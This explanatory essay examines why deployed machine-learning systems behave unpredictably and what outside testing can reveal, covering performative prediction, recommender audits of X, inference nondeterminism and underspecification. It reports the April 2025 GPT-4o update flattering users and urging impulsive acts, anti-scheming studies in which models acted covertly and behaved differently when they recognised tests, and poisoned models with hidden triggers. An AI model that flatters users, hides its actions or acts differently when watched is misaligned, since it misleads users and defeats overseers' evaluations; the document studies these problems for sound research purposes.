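A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Traffic forecasts are another of the paper's examples, because drivers change their routes in response.

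Instead of the fixed distribution that statistical learning assumes, Perdomo and colleagues use D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of a model with weights θ. Developers who notice that their data have changed usually retrain:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z from D(θ(t))

The loss measures how wrong the model is, and t is the number of retraining rounds. Each model is trained on data that the previous model influenced, and it changes the data again once people use it.

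In the simplest case, the model is a single number. Imagine a shop that predicts the weekly sales of a product and gives the product more shelf space when the prediction is high. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the mean of the latest sales. If mean sales are 10 + 0.5 × the last prediction, and the first prediction is 0, the next ones are 10, 15 and 17.5. Other responses from customers lead to very different results:

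| Mean sales | Predictions after 0 | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 + 0.5 × last prediction | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approach 20 |
| 10 + 1.2 × last prediction | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Grow without limit |
| 10 − 1 × last prediction | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternate forever |

The code and the starting weight are identical in all three cases. Only the multiplier differs, and it describes how shelf space affects customers, so nobody could find it by inspecting the model. (Real sales would stop growing at some point, when the shop ran out of shelves or customers.)

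A prediction of 20 in the first case brings about average sales of 20, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most the distribution can shift per unit of change in the weights. γ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves, and β is an upper limit on how quickly its slope changes. For squared error in the shop example, both are 2, so γ/β is 1 and the multiplier must lie between −1 and 1. With a multiplier of 0.5, every round halves the distance to the stable prediction, from 20 to 10 to 5. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining can fail to converge.

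A stable model does not always have the smallest error. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.7 + 0.2 × (prediction − 0.5). Retraining settles at a prediction of 0.75, which matches the resulting chance of heads and has an average squared error of 0.1875. A prediction of 0.83 is too high, because it raises the chance of heads to only about 0.77, but its error is slightly lower, at about 0.183. The higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Similarly, a developer who selects models only for low error after deployment could favour one that makes its users more predictable.

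The theory assumes that the same model produces the same distribution of data whenever the developer deploys it. This can be at best approximately true of a shop or a social network, because people's habits change for other reasons too. Perdomo and colleagues also expect that developers will usually not know how the model changes the data.

### Popularity in recommenders

Recommenders can turn small chance differences into large ones. Suppose two equally good posts have 6 likes and 5 likes, and a feed shows everyone whichever has more. If one viewer in ten likes the post they see, the posts have 106 and 5 likes after 1,000 views. Someone who reads the code learns that popular posts come first, but not which post became popular or that a single early like made the difference.

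In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this loop on language models used as recommenders. They took 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people and repeatedly had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose 10 posts out of 100. When the models were given only the text, the people whose posts they chose had about 57,000 followers on average, compared with 6,300 for those whose posts they didn't choose. When the input also included each post's likes and reposts, the average follower count for chosen posts rose to about 116,000, and their average number of likes rose from 2.8 to 7.8.

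Past attention therefore affects what these models recommend next. Because a few authors have very large audiences, the averages are a poor guide to a typical recommendation. Pagan and colleagues also ran only one step, without showing the chosen posts to people and feeding the new likes back to the models, so they did not measure how quickly the advantage would grow.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

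User feedback can also change a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward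 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is the main signal plus k times the chance of a thumbs-up. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 0.6 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 0.9 chance. With k = 0.5, the totals are 1.10 and 1.05, so training favours the frank answer. If k rises to 1 and both signals stay the same, the totals are 1.40 and 1.50, so training favours the flattering answer even though no one told the model to flatter.

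OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good | None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measurements did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | The testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy |
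| Safety tests | Did not stop the launch | Mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users |

The trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up data as the new reward signal. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will score well in both training and the trial, so the trial was a poor check on the training. OpenAI trusted the positive results from the trial over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

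OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without any change to the weights. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer, so it doesn't measure how months of agreement affect them.

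All of this comes from OpenAI, and outsiders could not check it against the training data. The company's account of the tests is more certain than its account of the cause, where it said only that the changes "may have played a part".

### The effect of earlier messages

An assistant's behaviour can change during a conversation even if its weights don't. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured how much it matters whether a user explains a task all at once or bit by bit. They split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems.

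In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. The split version mentions the melting last, so a model that has already answered "3 hours" must then change its answer.

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, using GPT-4o-mini to play the user and reveal at most one piece of an instruction per message. They ran ten conversations for every instruction in each condition, more than 200,000 in total. Performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction in its first message. The rewording needed to split the instructions explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message.

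Laban and Hayashi used the ten repetitions of each instruction to compare each model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). The good runs were 16% worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but it was much harder to predict whether they would do it on a given run.

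Setting the temperature to 0, so that the system always picks the most probable token, reduced the gap for GPT-4o from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the instruction came in one message, but a gap of around 30 points remained in the split conversations. A small difference in an early reply becomes part of the input for every later one, so two conversations that begin almost identically can end very differently.

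Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers. In a further test on four of the tasks, the simulated user repeated all the information in a final message:

| Condition | GPT-4o's average score |
| --- | --- |
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 90.9 |
| Pieces spread over several messages | 59.1 |
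| Pieces spread over several messages, then all repeated at the end | 76.6 |

A model scored 90.9 when it was given information at the start of a conversation and 76.6 when it was given the same information at the end. Its weights were the same both times, so the earlier messages must have caused the difference.

Real users may be more or less helpful than simulated ones, but Laban and Hayashi think real conversations probably go worse, because their simulated users always supplied everything the model needed. The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% figure may not apply to current ones.

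Many assistants also carry information from one conversation to the next. With this memory on, two people who send the same question may get different answers because of what each wrote weeks ago. OpenAI found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happens generally.

### Agents on live websites

An agent's input also changes with every action it takes. When it clicks a link, it receives a new page and chooses its next action from a longer history. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) used full access to a model's internals to study a common mistake in such agents. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, carry out tasks on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at each step. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model named a page element that was not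 on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not listed.

A linear probe could predict these mistakes before the model had written anything. Given one invented and one valid action, it ranked the invented one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues also pushed the model's internal activity along a direction found by such a probe, which corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. The correction lost much of its effect when they gave the model the same options in a different format, as a numbered list, because the probe had partly learned the format.

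Explaining the mistakes was harder still. The best adjustment to particular components of the network fixed only 8.9% of them. The input that mattered also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element before, so it could recover the element from its history even when the researchers scrambled the list of actions. Comparing a good run with a bad one didn't help much, because the two runs soon reached different pages.

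These results concern one small model and one kind of mistake, so they give no error rate for agents in general. They do show why the previous section's methods are hard to extend to agents. Those methods work best on a fixed prompt that researchers can alter one piece at a time. Aghzal and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the directions a model uses to represent things can change dramatically during a conversation. A probe that works on the first message may therefore give wrong results by the twentieth.

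### Other people's requests

Even at temperature 0, which should leave nothing to chance, the same prompt can produce different replies on the same server. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

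Many people assumed that the order varies because a graphics chip runs many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave a different explanation. The company, an AI developer, pointed out that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. What varies is the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together:

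1. With a large batch, there is enough work for each processor core to calculate whole sums by itself.
2. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a sum between several cores and then combines their partial results.
3. The split changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.
4. If two tokens have almost the same score, the change in rounding can reverse their order.

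The number of requests processed together in a batch can affect a reply, although the other users' text does not leak into it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates this batch effect from the randomness of sampling. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, makes the sampling repeatable but does not remove the batch effect.

Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 on an open-weight Qwen model and got 80 different replies, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, according to the blog post *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so one difference could lead to more.

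The company's fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. The method is slower. Its overhead was about 61.5% at first, and the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced it to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly use deterministic methods for debugging and verification rather than to serve the public. It proposes generating text quickly, checking it with a deterministic calculation and redoing it where the two differ.

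Processing a text in a batch rarely changes any single token, but a longer answer is more likely to contain a change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same text both alone and in a batch of 32. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the most probable token changed at 320 of 32,640 steps, or about 1%. If each step has an independent 1% chance of changing, an 80-token answer has about a 55% chance of at least one change. In their test on school maths problems, 53.8% of answers differed between the two conditions. With 32-bit numbers, which need about twice the memory and computation, no token changed in the 32,640 steps.

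Testing can easily miss the problem. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used texts of exactly 512 tokens, the batch made no difference, because the software happened to add the numbers in the same order. Someone who tested only at that length would conclude that the system was deterministic. At 384 tokens, the effect disappeared for a batch of 32 but not for a batch of 8 or 16.

Hardware can affect a model's output too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) attributes differences in output between graphics chips to software that chooses different calculation methods for each chip. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and again found that using 32-bit numbers almost eliminates the variation. A researcher who downloads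 a model's weights and code may therefore still fail to reproduce the exact reply a user received.

### People adapt

People change what they do when they know a system is judging them. Perdomo and colleagues model loan applicants who can alter the facts in their applications at a cost. Suppose the bank's risk score rises by θ for each unit of some quantity x, such as the number of credit lines. An applicant who changes x to x′ gains by lowering her score but pays a cost that grows with the square of the change:

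benefit − cost = −θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε)

Her best choice is x′ = x − εθ. If θ is 2 and ε is 0.5, she closes one credit line. She looks safer, but in this model her chance of repaying is the same as before. Applicants make the biggest changes to the facts with the largest weights, so the information the bank relied on most becomes less trustworthy. After X published its ranking weights, people circulated advice on writing posts, which encourages the same kind of response.

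People who teach a system on purpose don't always follow its rules either. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which users trained a simulated agent to bake a cake by rewarding its actions. The experimenters explained that users could not direct the agent's next action, but many still rewarded an object, such as an empty bowl, to get the agent to pick it up. The learning algorithm treated this as a reward for something the agent had already done. When the researchers changed the system to let users give such hints, the agent learned much better. In another study, a robot asked its teachers so many questions that some of them lost track of what they were teaching.

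Users can also find new purposes for a system. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A model that agrees too readily can do much more harm when someone asks whether to leave a partner or stop taking a medicine than when they want help wording an email.

### Unpredictable or unmeasured?

Many of these surprises were predictable in principle. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the April update and could have tested for it, as it later decided to do. Someone who knew all the requests on the server could calculate every reply exactly, even though the effect of batch size looks random to a user. No one can predict from the weights how a particular long conversation will go, but Laban and Hayashi could measure how often such conversations fail.

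Retraining loops are harder to forecast, especially when the feedback is strong, because a small error in measuring the feedback can then cause a large error in the forecast. The shop could estimate its multiplier by varying the shelf space in different branches. If the true multiplier is 0.5 and the shop estimates 0.52, it expects predictions to settle at 20.8 instead of 20. If the true multiplier is 1.2 and the shop estimates 1.25, an error of about the same relative size, it expects the twentieth prediction to be about 3,430 instead of about 1,870.

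Sometimes no published prediction can be right. A forecast that a road will be jammed is a little like this if enough drivers believe it and stay away. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining only makes the prediction jump between 0 and 1. But an observer who keeps her own forecast private can predict every step correctly, because her forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

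New uses put a practical limit on what developers can test before a release. They can test for flattery and check how the system handles long conversations and busy servers, but they have no data on habits that people will form only after months with the system. A week-long trial can't provide that data, however many users take part.

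## What can be learned by testing a system from outside?

Someone who has neither the code nor the weights of a system can still give it inputs and record what comes out. This tests the system as people use it, with its weights, configuration, filters and feedback loops in place, so testers can learn things that the code alone does not show. Joshua Kroll calls knowledge based on measured inputs, outputs and outcomes extensional understanding. It is always incomplete, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the inputs a large system may receive.

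### Methods of auditing

Researchers call a systematic test of this kind an algorithm audit. Bekavac and Mayer list five established methods, four of which work from outputs alone. The methods differ in how much the researcher controls, and so in what the researcher can learn about causes.

In a controlled query, the researcher changes one part of the input and keeps the rest the same. She might send a hiring model the same CV twice, changing only the name. If the weights and settings stay fixed and nothing is random, the name must have caused any difference between the two scores. This shows the name's effect for that CV only. With a chat assistant, she would have to repeat each version many times, because the replies vary even when the input is identical.

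Researchers learn little about a feed from single queries, because its output depends on the account's history. So they create test accounts, often called sock puppets, and have them browse. Researchers can control what each account does, but a script that likes every tenth post doesn't behave much like a person.

Real users can also donate data, for example by installing a browser extension that records their feeds. This shows what people see. But a person's feed reflects her own earlier choices as well as the platform's, so researchers can't tell from the data alone whether the users' choices or the platform's explain a difference between two feeds.

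In a randomised experiment, chance decides which version of a system each person uses. With enough people, the groups using each version are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference between them is an effect of the assignment. The experiment measures the average effect of the whole version, but not the separate effects of its parts.

### An experiment with 4,965 users of X

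In 2023 X let its users choose between the For You feed and a feed called Following, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used this choice and was run without the company's help. The researchers recruited active users in the United States and paid each of them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. 4,965 people completed surveys before and after the experiment.

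The study consisted of two experiments. In one, about half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on. In the other, about half of the 3,759 people who had been using For You switched it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the significant ones.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
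| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01, not significant |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02, not significant |
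| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These effects are small. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Of those who switched to the For You feed, 25.2% considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect, probably because of a feedback loop. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to For You ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. People who later turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, so they keep seeing those accounts' posts in their chronological feeds. This may also explain why a large 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram, which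 only tested switching the algorithm off, found no political effects.

Another explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who keep the default. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out differences in personality. The sample was too small to compare groups reliably, though the effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

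Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of the two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in For You, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by news organisations were 58% less common there, and posts by political activists were 27% more common.

### An audit with 1,120 artificial users

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used a language model instead of the usual scripts to operate test accounts on X. They wrote descriptions of 14 imaginary Americans, based on census data and a survey of political types, and gave each description to 80 accounts. From 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the presidential election, the accounts browsed in eight sessions a day, four on each of two feeds. For every post, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose whether to like it,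 follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, as the person described would. The researchers recorded more than 200,000 views of posts.

For each type of content, the audit compares its share of the two feeds:

amplification = (share of For You ÷ share of Following − 1) × 100%

Right-leaning posts, for example, made up 14.9% of the Following feed. Amplification of 23.3% means that they made up about 18.4% of For You.

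| Content | Share of Following | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Setting groups against each other | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

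\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning posts in For You than in Following, so For You was not simply giving people more of what they agreed with. The two groups differed greatly on toxic posts, which increased on average but only for left-leaning accounts.

The design also separates what users do from who they appear to be. Of the 80 accounts with the same description, 20 kept a matching profile. The others came in groups of 20 that differed from it in one respect: a different age, a name that suggested another gender, or an internet address in another place. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so a systematic difference between the groups would come from the platform's response to the profile. In the notation of Morosini and colleagues, the effect of changing a profile from s0 to s1 is

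Δ = E[Y | s1, π] − E[Y | s0, π]

where Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, E is its average and π is the fixed behaviour.

These changes had no clear effect on average across all 14 descriptions. When Morosini and colleagues examined each description separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance, and they went in different directions. An audit that reported only the average would have missed them. The researchers call this separate analysis exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

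GPT-4o may like different posts than a person would, and its choices influence what the feed shows next. All the accounts were new, and X may treat established users differently. The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because the accounts followed users X had suggested.

### What caused the tilt?

The two studies agree on the main point, though one used real people in 2023 and the other used artificial ones in 2024. Nobody could have found this by reading the code. The code audit described earlier found nothing in the release that ranks posts by political leaning. The effect on opinions also depends on how people react to what they see, which isn't in the code.

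Neither study explains the tilt. Conservative posts may have attracted more replies, which the ranking weighted heavily in 2023. More of their authors may have paid for checkmarks, which multiplied a post's score at the time. Or the tilt may come from the choice of candidate posts, since For You includes accounts the user doesn't follow. Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking in a simulation because neither audits nor field experiments can change a single component and leave the rest alone. Elon Musk's purchase of the company is unlikely to fully explain the tilt, since Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before he bought it.

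The Leibniz-HBI institute claimed that X's new model favours right-wing populists because their posts provoke more reactions. The two studies make a tilt more plausible but provide no evidence that reactions cause it, and both took place before X replaced the old ranking system in 2026. An outside test describes the version running at the time, and the platform can change it without telling anyone.

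### How many tests are enough?

A system with 20 yes/no inputs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible cases. At 1,000 tests a second, a computer could try them all in under 18 minutes. With 40 such inputs, it would need about 35 years. A paragraph of text contains far more than 40 yes/no choices, so testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs.

Suppose 3,000 random tests show no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

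(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But if people use the system a million times a day, the result is compatible with up to 1,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

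The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If a poisoned model's secret keyword occurs by chance in one of every ten million prompts, the chance that 3,000 random prompts include it is about 0.03%. But an attacker who knows the keyword can make the model fail every time.

Testers can also search for failures by trying the prompts they think are most likely to cause them. They usually find more failures this way, but they can't use the results to calculate how often the system fails in ordinary use.

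### Equal scores, different models

Even a large and representative test may not distinguish a good model from a bad one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples set aside from the same source as the training data). Which of these models it produces is more or less arbitrary, and they may behave very differently once conditions change.

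One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknown numbers, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and this rate is all one can learn from the case counts. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 1.2 and D = 1, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But with the first pair about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second about 1.5%.

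Large networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same code and data, changing only the random seed. They then tested the classifiers on ordinary photographs and on altered ones:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between the 50 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
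| Blurred by motion | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A model's score on ordinary photographs did not help predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

The paper reports similar results for a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions, which differed only in the random numbers at the start of their final training stage, did about equally well on the standard test, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera not represented in the training data. In a language task, some models relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do, although their accuracy was nearly the same.

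A hospital that tests one version of a machine-learning system can't assume that a retrained version will behave the same, even if the code, the data and the test score haven't changed. It can check how the retrained version handles new cameras and other foreseeable changes, using what D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests. But these tests help only if somebody has thought of the conditions that matter.

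### When a model recognises the test

Testing is also less reliable if the system behaves differently during a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, tried to train two models not to pursue goals covertly, for example by hiding their actions from the user. They taught the models to read and reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting. In the tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

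Apollo Research and OpenAI warned in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the results. After anti-scheming training, the share of cases in which the models mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed only at improving capabilities, it rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also edited the models' written reasoning and found that adding or removing remarks such as "this might be an alignment test" changed how often the models acted covertly.

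If each additional mention of being tested corresponded to one avoided covert action, recognising the tests would explain about a sixth of the improvement for o3 (2.2 of 12.6 points) and more than half for o4-mini (4.6 of 8.4 points). A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, which the transcripts would not show.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three families of closed models, the newest scored highest.

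Some of this may be recognition of style. In a separate comparison, all six models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so the choice of examples can change a model's score. Li and colleagues correct for part of this effect. They also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that the models would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

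*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. The same paper reports that simple probes of six models' internal activity can distinguish test prompts from real ones to some extent. Researchers with white-box access can also suppress such a signal to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this kind of intervention changed behaviour relevant to safety.

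### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can't evaluate a system rigorously if they can only give it inputs and see its outputs. They have to guess which of countless inputs to try, and they can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

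White-box access, which includes access to a model's weights, allows more efficient searches. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of 1,000 input numbers most influences a network's output. If she can only query the network, she can change the numbers one at a time, which takes about 1,000 queries. If she has the weights, she can calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, and get all 1,000 answers with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. She can repeat this calculation to move step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. She can also train the model a little further to see whether it shows a harmful ability that ordinary prompts did not reveal.

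Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data, source code and the developer's own test results. The GPT-4o update shows why this matters, because users could see that the model flattered them, but only OpenAI could report that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up ratings.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because the results of outside testing are evidence about the actual system. Auditors can easily repeat queries and use the same method whatever model is inside, and the developer takes less risk than it would by sharing the weights. The paper also argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong if the system can recognise a test, or if its inputs in practice depend on months of earlier use.

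Outside testing has sometimes done as well as inspection. In Liu and Yang's experiments with small clinical networks, hiding the weights from GPT-6 Astra made no measurable difference. Measuring X's feed was a better way to assess its political tilt than reading the code. Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim has some support for source code, but that support does not extend to weights, training data or internal documents.

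In these successful cases, a limited sample was enough. The clinical networks were simple enough for a few thousand queries to cover, and the tilt of X's feed was an average over many thousands of posts, which a sample can measure well. A hidden trigger is a rare event that a sample will probably miss, so Casper and colleagues have the better argument here. However, white-box methods have so far done little more than identify which of two models is suspicious.

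To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. They also want every audit to disclose what access the auditors had. Finding no failure in 3,000 tests is much more reassuring if the auditors could also use the weights to search for inputs that would cause one.

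## Does knowing what a system was designed to do make it understandable?

People who know what a system is for can predict some of its behaviour without testing it or looking inside, by working out what follows from its builders' goal and how they measured success. But the intended function of a learned system is only a claim about what it does, and somebody has to check that claim. How much knowing the purpose helps people understand the system depends on how well the builders checked and whether others can see the results.

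### The argument from purpose

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People build or buy every system for some purpose.
2. Before they use it, somebody decides that it is good enough for that purpose.
3. The decision rests on reasons, such as requirements, comparisons with alternatives and test results.
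4. Other people can examine these reasons even if nobody can follow the mechanism.
5. If the people affected by a system can't understand it, those who control it have either withheld their reasons or never had good ones.

On this view, someone who calls a system inscrutable makes a category error by looking in the tool for an explanation that only the people who chose it can give. Kroll borrows a term from logic and calls knowledge of a system's goals, requirements and design "intensional" understanding. An extensional definition lists the members of a set, such as 2, 4, 6 and 8, while an intensional definition gives a rule, such as "the even numbers between 1 and 9". Unlike a record of past inputs and outputs, a rule also covers cases that nobody has listed.

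Aircraft designers start from invariants, properties that must always hold. For example, when the pilot moves a control, the matching surface on the wing or tail must always respond. The designers therefore require several motors to move the surface, so that it still responds if one fails. An engineer who knows the invariant understands why there are more motors than the job seems to need, a reason she might not guess from a wiring diagram.

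Kroll wants outsiders to ask similar questions about software. Who set the requirements? Which alternatives did the builders reject, and why? Would a harmful result have occurred under every alternative or only under the one they chose? How do they know the finished system meets the requirements? Tests are often the best record of what the builders wanted, since some teams write tests before the program.

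Sometimes you can predict a surprising result from a single requirement. American courts use a tool called COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll points out that this disparity follows mathematically from the groups' arrest rates and the requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. The table shows how, using invented numbers.

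| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New arrest after release | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk rating | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk rating and new arrest | 300 | 180 |
| High-risk rating, no new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| Wrong high-risk ratings among people with no new arrest | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

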